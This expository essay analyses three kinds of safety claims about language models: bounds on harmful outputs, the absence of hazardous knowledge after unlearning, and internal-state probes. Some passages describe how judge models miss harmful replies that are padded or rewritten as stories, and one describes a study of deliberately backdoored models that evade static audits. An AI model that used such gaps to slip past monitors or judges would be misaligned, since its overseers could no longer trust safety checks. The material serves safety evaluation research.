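# Three ways to state that a language model is safe: by its outputs, by the knowledge it lacks, and by its internal states

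## Three ways to say that a language model is safe

A language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation of it. Companies sell such models as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a new model. Some claims based on these evaluations concern the text that the model produces. Others concern what anyone could get the model to do, and a newer kind concerns the numbers inside the model while it runs.

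Developers rely on all three. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a defence that layers trained refusals, classifiers that screen the system as a whole, and classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic has made claims about what a model cannot do in relation to chemical and biological weapons. "The model is safe" could mean any of the three, and a model can be safe in one sense but not in another.

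### A model and a restricted procedure

Suppose a developer's only rule for its model is that it must not help anyone carry out a certain restricted laboratory procedure. The procedure is legal for a few licensed people and dangerous when anyone else does it. The developer can't block the whole subject because the procedure is closely related to ordinary science that students ask about every day.

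The prompt, x, is the text that a user sends. A model produces its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a random draw based on these probabilities picks one, and that token is added to the text for the next step. The probability of the whole output, y, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. The output distribution for x is the set of all possible outputs and their probabilities. Because the draws are random, a user who asks the same question twice may get a refusal the first time and an answer the second.

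A language model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. Activations are numbers the model computes anew for each prompt. Each layer computes a vector of them, h(x), and passes it on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models in which this vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

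A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm and what access and resources they have. A curious teenager with a chat window can change only the prompt, while a funded group that has downloaded the weights can also change the model. A claim about the laboratory procedure may therefore be true when the threat is the teenager but false when it is the group.

### The claims in symbols

The output claim, in plain words, is that whatever anyone types, the model almost never writes out help with the procedure. In symbols:

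For every prompt x in X: P[H(x, y) = 1] ≤ ε, where y comes from the output distribution for x.

The output predicate H is a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. H needs the prompt because the output "the second one, at the lower setting" is harmless after a question about ovens but may be harmful after a question about the procedure. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use a fixed set of forbidden outputs instead. A fixed set is simpler and convenient for proofs, but the output about the lower setting would be either always forbidden or always permitted.

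Applying H in practice also requires a judge. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) suggests a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier, or human moderators, and lets the chosen judge define harm. It is better to define H separately from the judge, since otherwise no judge could be wrong.

The developer still has to specify H, X and ε. X might be the few hundred prompts of a public benchmark or every string that fits into the model's input, and these choices give very different claims. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the harm probability of a model that samples its output is rarely exactly zero, so ε usually has to be above zero. Even a small ε can allow a large risk over many replies, because the bound applies to each reply separately. At ε = 0.001, a user who sends the worst permitted prompt a thousand times has up to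 a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A weaker variant of the claim bounds only the average harm probability over some distribution of prompts, so a particular prompt could still be very likely to produce harm.

The knowledge-absence claim is that nobody can get help with the procedure out of this model, because the model doesn't have it to give. Developers try to make it true by unlearning (removing the knowledge after training) or by data filtering (keeping the relevant documents out of training). In symbols:

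For every elicitation procedure e of cost at most B: |S(e) − c| ≤ δ.

An elicitation procedure is anything a person does to bring out what a model can do, from clever prompting to fine-tuning. S(e) is the model's score on a test about the hazardous topic after procedure e, and c is the score expected from guessing, for instance 25% on questions with four options. The formula uses the absolute value of the difference because a model that gets nearly every four-option question wrong must contain information about the right answers in order to avoid them.

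The blanks here are the topic, the budget B and the score (with its margin δ). B matters most, because without a budget the claim would be false of any model that can learn, since fine-tuning on a full description of the procedure would teach the model that procedure. B is best taken from the threat model, but developers do not always connect the two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an audit of developers' safety policies, gave half marks to a policy that names prompting, fine-tuning and tool use as elicitation methods without linking them to what a likely attacker would try. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes any capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

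Real claims of this type tend to be looser than the formula. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic concluded that a well-resourced team could not use this model to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel chemical or biological weapon requires. The threat model is explicit, and the standard is human expertise rather than a quiz score near chance. For a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic used the word "limited" in place of δ to describe the added help to people who otherwise lack the ability to build such weapons, and stated some uncertainty about it.

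The internal-state claim is that nothing inside the model, as it processes a prompt, looks like harmful intent. In symbols:

For every prompt x in X: w·h(x) + b ≤ τ.

The left-hand side is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector by the matching number in the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The resulting value measures how far the activation lies to one side of a flat boundary. Tsatsos explains that only movement along w changes this value. If the vector has 4,096 entries, the activation can move any distance in the 4,095 directions at right angles to w without changing the value.

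The blanks are the layer, the probe and the threshold τ, and specifying the layer involves several choices. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, read the same layer of the same models in two ways, by taking the largest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens and by taking the last token alone. The two directions for harm were about 73° apart. The threshold also has no meaning without the probe's w and b, because doubling both doubles every score.

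The internal-state claim has a further difficulty that the other two lack, because Tsatsos and Llorente-Saguer both trained their probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a probe should fire when someone asks for the restricted procedure, and a model that refuses may do so because it has registered the request as harmful. A low reading on that prompt would therefore be a bad sign. The claim counts in favour of safety only if the probe tracks something closer to a plan to help, or if X leaves out openly harmful requests. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) moves towards the first of these. Its probe reads the activations before the first token of the reply, and the paper interprets the score as the probability that the input will elicit a harmful response.

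Knowledge and behaviour need to be separated in much the same way. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately and does not add up the scores. A model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to provide them, while another may refuse most requests but give usable instructions in the few it answers.

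### Precision and checkability

Two questions apply to each claim. The first is whether the claim is precise. A claim is precise if two competent people would agree on whether it is true of a model when both have the weights, unlimited computing power, every output distribution, every activation and the result of every elicitation procedure. If they still disagree, no experiment will help them, because they disagree about what the claim means. The second question is whether anyone can check that the claim is true, and what access and resources they would need.

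Writers on AI governance often treat precision and verifiability together. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines verifiable claims as statements on which evidence can bear, and adds that they are "sufficiently precise to be falsifiable". That is a reasonable definition of a good claim, but a claim can have either quality without the other.

For a fixed prompt about the procedure and a fixed classifier as judge, the probability of a harmful output is an exact number, and the two competent people would agree on it. But nobody can calculate it by brute force, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 outputs of 100 tokens, so researchers settle for statistical bounds. Amer and colleagues show that some policies can be defined exactly even though no algorithm can decide for every possible output whether it violates them.

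The opposite case is a claim that the model gives "no meaningful help" with the procedure. A developer can check this by showing transcripts to a panel of chemists and counting their votes. But a second panel with a different idea of "meaningful" could vote the other way on the same transcripts.

The three claims also require different access to test. Anyone who can chat with the model can gather some evidence on the output claim. An auditor testing the internal-state claim needs the activations, and therefore either the weights or the developer's cooperation. An auditor testing the knowledge-absence claim against an attacker who can fine-tune the model must be able to fine-tune it too.

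A claim can be precise and easy to check without being relevant. "No output contains a word from this list" is precise, and a judge can instantly check any given output against it. But it is nearly useless for the laboratory procedure, because a paraphrase can avoid the listed words. Amer and colleagues make the general point that enforcing a policy exactly does not establish that the policy captures safety.

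### Counterexamples and passed tests

Each of the claims begins with "for every", so a single case that breaks the inequality refutes it, and testing can prove it only by checking every case. No tester will manage this, because there are more possible prompts than any test can cover, and nobody has a complete list of the elicitation procedures that fit a given budget.

The three claims need different counterexamples. A prompt whose probe value exceeds τ refutes the internal-state claim, and a single pass through the model is enough to check it. One harmful reply refutes the output claim only if ε = 0, because any larger ε allows some harmful replies. To refute a larger ε, the tester has to send the same prompt repeatedly until the harmful share is clearly above ε. Ten harmful replies out of twenty would refute ε = 0.001 for practical purposes. To refute the knowledge-absence claim, the tester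 needs an elicitation procedure within budget that moves the score away from chance by more than δ, and by more than luck would explain.

Passing a test proves much less than failing one. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) observe in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that when a model refuses a request, the tester learns only that this particular output was safe, and nothing about the other outputs the model might have produced. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a similar limit for capabilities. A behavioural test shows that a model can do at least so much, but it gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. In September 2026 OpenAI similarly cautioned in its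 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Passed tests are decent evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. Kaur compared a clean run of 520 prompts with a run that produced one harmful output. For deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that, the clean run provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as the other run. For deciding whether the rate is one in 10,000 or half that, the run with the harmful output provides about 26 times as much. If the claim is that a model is incapable of something under any elicitation, a reproduced failure nearly settles the matter, while a clean run hardly changes the odds.

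A counterexample also has to contradict the claim that was made. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, fine-tuned three small models to refuse harmful requests as before but to comply once someone adds a small fixed vector to their activations. Static audits, which observe a model without changing it, produced the same verdict for these models as for the originals, whether the audit used outputs or a probe. When the researchers searched for small perturbations of the activations, they got harmful compliance on 54 to 86% of prompts, compared with 3 to 48% for the originals. These results refute the assumption that an output claim about an untouched model also holds against attackers who can reach its internal states, but they don't refute the output claim itself. The researchers built these models on purpose and do not suggest that ordinary training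 produces them.

### False alarms and misses

Judges and probes make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is a harmless item that they flag, such as a student's question about ordinary chemistry, and a miss is a harmful item that they let through. Amer and colleagues call a guard "sound" if it has no misses and "permissive" if it has no false alarms. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but it is hard to be both.

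The choice of τ determines how a probe trades missed harmful prompts against false alarms. Llorente-Saguer reports a probe that scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 98% of the time. But with τ set so that only 1% of harmless prompts raise a false alarm, the probe catches about 80% of the harmful ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one request in 10,000 concerns the restricted procedure, 10,000 requests produce about a hundred false alarms and, on average, less than one real catch. Tsatsos found false-alarm rates of 29 to 42% on harmless prompts chosen because they sound alarming. False alarms do more harm when a probe checks a reply as the model writes it, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), because a single flag blocks the rest of the reply.

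The same errors occur in tests of a whole model. Kaur uses the term "false certification" for cases where a model that sometimes produces harmful output passes a test with no observed failures. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would pass a 520-prompt benchmark with no failures about 59% of the time.

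## Claims about what the model outputs

The output claim concerns what causes the harm. If a model helps a stranger with the restricted laboratory procedure, it does so through text or through an action that the text triggers. The claim covers this text whether the model copied the instructions from a document in the prompt or learned them in training.

Testing a claim about outputs does not require a theory of how the model works internally. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) treats a model as a black box that turns prompts into replies. It argues that methods that analyse the weights do not scale to modern language models, lose too much precision, and are no use to outsiders when a company keeps its weights private. Researchers would also have to rebuild these methods for each new architecture. They can use the same test of outputs on a model with a different design, a model that reads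 images, or a system made of several models.

Even the text that a model writes just before its answer is a poor substitute for the answer when checking for safety. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on a coding task. For 22% of one model's chains whose drafted code passed a security check, and 49% of the other's, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code.

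A harmful output is also evidence that anyone can read, and a single one refutes the claim that a model never produces harmful output. Developers can use these outputs too, and Nazeri and colleagues suggest training the model further on the harmful replies their method finds. A specific failure is more useful to an engineer than a failure rate. For example, Chaudhary and colleagues found a case where a vision-language model told a self-driving car to proceed despite nearby road barriers.

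### Which prompts the claim covers

Let p(x) be the probability that the model's reply to prompt x is harmful. The output claim can then mean any of the following:

- **One given prompt:** p(x) ≤ ε for a single x. The only chance involved is the model's own random draw of tokens.
- **All prompts:** p(x) ≤ ε for every x that fits into the model's input. A developer needs this version when an attacker can type anything, because the attacker will look for the worst prompt.
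- **Prompts from a distribution:** the average of p(x) is at most ε when prompts come from some distribution D, such as last month's user traffic. A variant limits the share of prompts in D for which p(x) exceeds a threshold.

Testing even the claim about one prompt takes more than one reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). When they took one reply per request, choosing the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, a difference that the single replies had not shown.

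Some of this increase could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of the requests at least one flag. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 18% in the same experiment, so the judge's false-alarm rate on that model's replies must have been well below one in 10,000. The rate would have to be much higher on the Llama replies to explain the 74%.

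A result for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 requests 25 times each, with no attempt to make the rewordings more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording and a 19% chance of giving one to the worst of the 25 rewordings.

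Trying every prompt is as infeasible as listing every output. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n prompts of n tokens. If V = 50,000, there are about 10^47 prompts of only ten tokens.

The model assigns each output a probability, so a tester can concentrate on the likely outputs and put an upper limit on how much the rest could matter. Prompts have no probabilities unless someone supplies a distribution. An attacker has no reason to follow it and may well choose a strange string that no ordinary user would type.

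### How judges apply the output predicate

The simplest way to judge a model's output is to search it for listed phrases. To test whether models leak private data, Wadhwa and colleagues counted a reply as a violation if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt company's emails. This works well because revealing the address is itself the harm. To detect insecure code, they used rules that match known bad patterns. These rules only approximate security because, as the researchers note, no program can decide in general whether code is secure.

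A rubric describes the harm in words, and a person or a general-purpose language model scores the reply against it. Angell and colleagues used this approach for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A language model gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and coherence, and they counted the reply as sycophantic if both scores were at least 50. A different cutoff would give a different failure rate for the same replies.

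To check for harmful content, researchers mostly use judge models, which are language models fine-tuned to label replies as harmful or harmless. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of four judges from 2024. They ran each judge on 100 replies from a public dataset, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labeled harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles, such as a story, and collected new human labels, which almost perfectly matched the old ones. Finally, they added harmless text before and after the original replies.

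| Judge | False alarms, original replies | Misses, original replies | Misses, rewritten as stories | Misses, harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original replies but missed every harmful reply after the researchers added padding. The HarmBench judge handled this padding, but its miss rate rose to 94% when they appended a much longer harmless passage. The story results are more worrying for routine testing because nobody wrote the stories to fool a judge. A model that happens to answer in a narrative style could get a better safety score without being any safer.

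The experiment included only 50 harmful replies, and newer judges may do better. But it shows that a judge doesn't have a single miss rate that testers can apply to every model.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose that a tester collects n independent replies and the judge, which for now makes no mistakes, flags none of them. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

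upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives about 1%. A model with a harm rate above 1% would produce 300 clean replies less than 5% of the time. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean replies. The 520-prompt benchmark in Kaur's example could support a bound of 0.6% at best.

Some papers report a slightly higher figure for the same data. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower ends, so the upper end for 300 clean replies is about 1.2%.

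The scope of the bound depends on how the tester collected the replies. If all 300 are replies to the same prompt, the bound applies to that prompt. If the tester drew 300 prompts at random from D and took one reply to each, the bound applies to the average over D. Thirty replies to each of ten prompts would not count as 300 independent samples from D, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

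No number of samples from D supports the claim about all prompts. Suppose a jailbreak works every time but makes up only a billionth of D. It adds one in a billion to the average, and three million samples would almost certainly not include it, but an attacker who knows it gets a harmful reply on the first try.

Angell and colleagues mention a scale of billions of queries a day. Even if only one reply in a million were harmful, every billion queries would produce about a thousand harmful replies.

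Real judges make mistakes, and a missed harmful reply looks like a clean one. Let m be the share of harmful replies that the judge misses. The judge then flags a reply with probability at least (1 − m)p, so n clean verdicts only show that (1 − m)p is below the old bound. Dividing by 1 − m gives the corrected version:

upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (1 − m)

If the judge misses 10% of harmful replies, the bound for 300 clean verdicts rises from 0.99% to 1.10%, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3.3 million clean verdicts instead of three million. These increases are small, and even a judge that misses half of the harmful replies only doubles the bound.

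But the correction assumes that the judge misses at most 10% of the harmful replies that *this* model would give to *these* prompts, and a tester usually knows the miss rate from some other set of replies. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, the HarmBench judge's miss rate was 12% on the original replies, which gives a corrected bound of 1.13%, and 36% on the stories, which gives 1.55%. With WildGuard's miss rate of 100%, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. This is the right result, because clean verdicts from a judge that misses every harmful reply are no evidence of safety.

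The miss rate is itself an estimate. WildGuard's 2% comes from one miss in 50 harmful replies, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on that rate is about 9%. A careful tester would use 9% in the formula and claim only 90% confidence in the result, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

False alarms can't make the upper bound too low, but they make it rare for a test to finish with no flagged replies. A judge with a 12% false-alarm rate would flag about 36 of 300 harmless replies. Someone then has to read the flagged replies, or the tester has to accept a much higher bound.

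### Bounds beyond simple counting

Several groups have recently tried to learn more than they can from counting failures. Each method below works on one prompt at a time or on prompts from a chosen distribution, so none puts an upper limit on harm over all prompts.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the harm probability for a single prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Once the judge flags a path as harmful, every reply that begins with that path counts as harmful. The true harm probability is therefore at least the total probability of the flagged paths, no matter how much of the tree is unexplored.

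Such paths are hard to find quickly. The researchers average the model's activations over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, take the difference between the two averages, and search first where the activations point in that direction. A bad direction wastes computing time but can't make the bound wrong, because the flagged paths are real outputs with known probabilities.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the method gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10^−14 for a prompt to Phi-4 and about 4 × 10^−7 for a prompt to Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave only upper bounds, of 26% and 5% respectively. The harm probability for Phi-4 therefore lay between 2 × 10^−14 and 26%, a range too wide to support a decision. If the lower figure were the true one, sending the prompt a billion times a day would produce about one harmful reply in 120 years.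 The result refutes the claim that Phi-4 never gives a harmful reply to this prompt, but not any claim with a realistic ε.

For a lower bound, the effects of misses and false alarms are also reversed. A miss only weakens the bound, while a false alarm can make it too high. The phrase lists in these experiments flag any reply that contains a listed term, even if the reply would help no one. The method returns the flagged replies, so a person can check them.

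Wadhwa and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the harm probability for one prompt. Their program, BEAVER, searches the same kind of tree but always extends the most probable unfinished reply. It tracks the total probability of acceptable replies, forbidden replies, and undecided replies. In their toy example, a model answers a request to list some files with a computer command, and the judge forbids commands such as ones that delete files. After eight runs of the model, acceptable replies make up 58% of the probability, forbidden ones 9%, and undecided ones 33%. The chance of a forbidden command is therefore between 9% and 42%. This range needs no confidence level because it doesn't rest on random samples.

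The BEAVER paper tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. It called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. For Llama-3.3-70B on insecure code, BEAVER classified 155 prompts as risky and 25 as safe, and could not decide the remaining 120. Of the methods here, BEAVER comes closest to a proof of safety for a given prompt, but a prompt classified as safe can still produce a violation up to 10% of the time. The tests also capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, a sentence or two, which is too short for usable instructions for a laboratory procedure. Longer replies are much harder to check because the number of possible replies grows quickly with length.

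BEAVER also gives a result for a distribution of prompts. The researchers combined ordinary requests with randomly assembled adversarial instructions, ran BEAVER on a random sample of the combinations, and computed a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the distribution. For leaked email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. The true share could be higher, partly because undecided prompts count as not risky.

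Lumos, built by Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for specifying the distribution D. For example, a tester can define a graph of related harmful questions, and the program picks random paths through it and turns each one into a conversation. D can therefore consist of whole conversations as well as single prompts. Lumos draws independent samples from D and computes a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, which gives lower and upper bounds on the failure rate over D.

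The main results are lower bounds on how often models fail. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave wrong and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts, which the researchers analyzed individually with BEAVER. Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical guarantees of this kind the strongest attainable for deployed systems, because isolated failures are inevitable in such a large space of inputs. That seems right for ordinary use, but the guarantees are less reassuring if an attacker might search for those failures.

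Angell and colleagues give up guaranteed bounds and estimate p(x) for one prompt at a time. They add a vector to the model's activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. They sample k replies y from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

estimate of p(x) = (1/k) × the sum of H(x, y) × M(y) / U(y)

M(y) is the probability that the original model gives reply y, and U(y) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely to give a harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires.

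The estimate is right on average over many runs, but a single run can give a value that is too high or, more dangerously, too low. If the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that the original model tends to write, most runs will miss it, and nothing in the output will reveal the problem.

These estimates can also help predict the worst case among new prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts in D whose harm probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts drawn from D exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. If 1% of prompts exceed τ, a batch of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. Both groups came from the same pool, so this doesn't show that the method would work on prompts from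 an attacker with a different style.

These methods lose part of the black-box advantage. Nazeri and colleagues' method needs the model's activations, BEAVER needs its token probabilities, and Angell and colleagues' method needs its weights to build the unsafe version. Outsiders can't use these methods on a model they can only chat with, although its developer can.

A developer would most like to publish an upper bound on risk over a distribution of prompts. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) offers one for a model that runs with a guard, a second model that judges the reply as it is written. When a passage looks too risky, the system goes back and generates that passage again. The researchers run this system on a calibration set of prompts and use the results to compute a bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the risk for new prompts of the same kind. They state the theorem as if it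 held for each reply, but the proof covers only the mean risk. In their experiments, two Llama models answered harmful requests from two public benchmarks, with adversarial strings attached, and the measured mean risk stayed below the bound.

The weak point is Kang and colleagues' definition of "risk" as one minus the probability that the guard assigns to the label "safe". The guard therefore scores replies that it has already helped to select. In the main experiment the guard was ShieldGemma, which missed half of the harmful replies in Eiras and colleagues' test.

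The correction for missed replies can't fix this. It assumes that the judge misses a known share of harmful replies, but the system redraws passages until the guard accepts them, so the harmful replies that get through are mostly ones the guard can't detect. With a strict guard that outputs only yes or no, the measured risk would be zero even if the system still helped people with the restricted procedure. To bound the actual harm, a tester would need a different judge for the final replies and would have to measure how often it misses harmful replies that the guard let through.

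## Claims that the model lacks hazardous knowledge

A guard can block only the harmful text it recognises, and refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. A model that never learned a restricted laboratory procedure has none to write out, even if a user rephrases the request, translates it or hides it in a story. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives this as its main argument for controlling what a model knows. Dual-use knowledge can do both good and harm. Virology, for example, helps people make vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen.

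The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen every prompt and reply, but someone who has the weights can run the model without that screening and train away its refusals. The developer can't recall the copies either, but if the released weights lack hazardous knowledge, every downloaded copy lacks it too.

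The absence of hazardous knowledge also survives ordinary changes to a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia articles to imitate the harmless fine-tuning companies do to adapt a model to their needs. This quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training, but models that had never seen the hazardous documents got no better at answering questions about biological threats.

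Removing knowledge doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise facts that only a few training documents contain. A model doesn't need such facts to write insults or agree to a harmful request. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

### Four meanings of "lacks"

People who say that a model lacks hazardous knowledge may mean any of four things, and a model can meet one of these standards while failing another.

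By one standard, a model lacks hazardous knowledge if it scores at chance on a test about the hazardous topic. A score clearly above or below the guessing rate violates the claim. On 1,270 questions with four options each, guessing gives a score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30% would violate the claim. This standard takes the least work to check, but it covers only one test in one format.

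**Equivalence to a model that never saw the data.** Suppose someone trains a second model from scratch on the same data without the hazardous documents. The claim is that |S(e) − S₀(e)| ≤ δ for every test and every elicitation procedure e, where S and S₀ are the first and second models' scores. The claim would fail if, for example, the first model relearned the topic from far fewer examples. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call this standard "true forgetting" in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They surveyed unlearning research up to mid-2026 and found no method that meets it. Researchers can train the second model when the models are small, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) takes its target scores on some benchmarks from a model retrained this way. For a frontier model, the second training run would cost about as much as the first. Training records are cheaper evidence, but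 a developer could forge them.

A developer can claim that restoring the hazardous knowledge would take more resources than the attacker in the threat model has. The developer has to state this budget in a particular unit, such as training steps, tokens of text, computing time or money. A single recovery within the budget disproves the claim. This standard doesn't distinguish between uncovering knowledge that was hidden in the weights and teaching the model something new, because the attacker ends up with the same model either way.

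**Inability at the hazardous task.** The claim is that the model can't do the task, or help a person do it, even with the best prompting, fine-tuning and tools available. A reproducible success disproves the claim. Of the four standards, this one is closest to the harm. A model can meet it despite knowing every relevant fact, if it can't put the facts together. A model that knows none of the facts can still fail it by reading a document that someone provides.

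### The WMDP benchmark

Most research on missing knowledge relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and spent more than $200,000 creating it. The published version has 3,668 four-option questions. About 1,270 of them concern biology, 1,990 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The benchmark is old for this field, but *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses it to score unlearning.

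The questions are proxies because a public list of questions and correct answers about building weapons would itself help people build them. Li and colleagues divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest level is general biology and computer science, which a model should keep. The middle level is expert topics such as reverse genetics, which includes ways of reconstructing viruses. The top level is instructions for weapons. WMDP tests the middle level to estimate the top one. Each question concerns something that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is close to it or is part of it. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, so the benchmark asks about components like these.

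At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether it gave away sensitive information.

These checks left Li and colleagues with 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, which they used to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy. But with only 122 questions, chance alone can move a score near 25% by almost eight points in either direction, and the private questions still tested knowledge, not the ability to do laboratory work.

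According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous because it may not be able to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

The multiple-choice format also makes the guessing rate uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly, so a model could score far above 25% without knowing any biology. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second, called a cloze test, used 1,076 questions and never showed the model the list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and corrected for the answer's length.

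### Unlearning by changing activations

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on a finished model, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive training. The steps are:

1. Keep an unchanged copy of the model, choose one layer, and draw a random direction u.
2. Give the model text on the hazardous topic, and adjust its weights so that the activations at that layer move towards c·u, a fixed multiple of the random direction.
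3. Give it ordinary text, and adjust its weights so that the activations stay close to those of the unchanged copy.
4. Alternate between the two until both goals are roughly met.

Training minimises the sum

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is hazardous text, x_r is ordinary text, h gives the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ gives those of the unchanged copy. The number α sets the weight on preserving ordinary knowledge. If the first term reaches zero, the later layers receive the same meaningless vector for any text on the hazardous topic.

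In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues calculated the direction from two prompts instead of choosing it at random. One prompt described the model as a novice at a topic such as bioterrorism, the other described it as an expert, and the direction was the difference between the resulting activations. This version lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

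In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used RMU to bring a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B, down to chance on WMDP biology, from 79.2% to 22.9%. They then asked the same questions without answer options. The model answered 8.4% correctly, refused almost none and got the rest wrong. In 13.8% of the replies, at least one of three judge models found actionable detail, such as procedures, materials or quantities. For the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the share was 39%, compared with 89% before unlearning. These figures may be too high, because one judge's false alarm is enough to flag a reply, and a wrong procedure may be useless to an attacker. Still, a multiple-choice score at chance doesn't show that the model's written answers contain no actionable detail.

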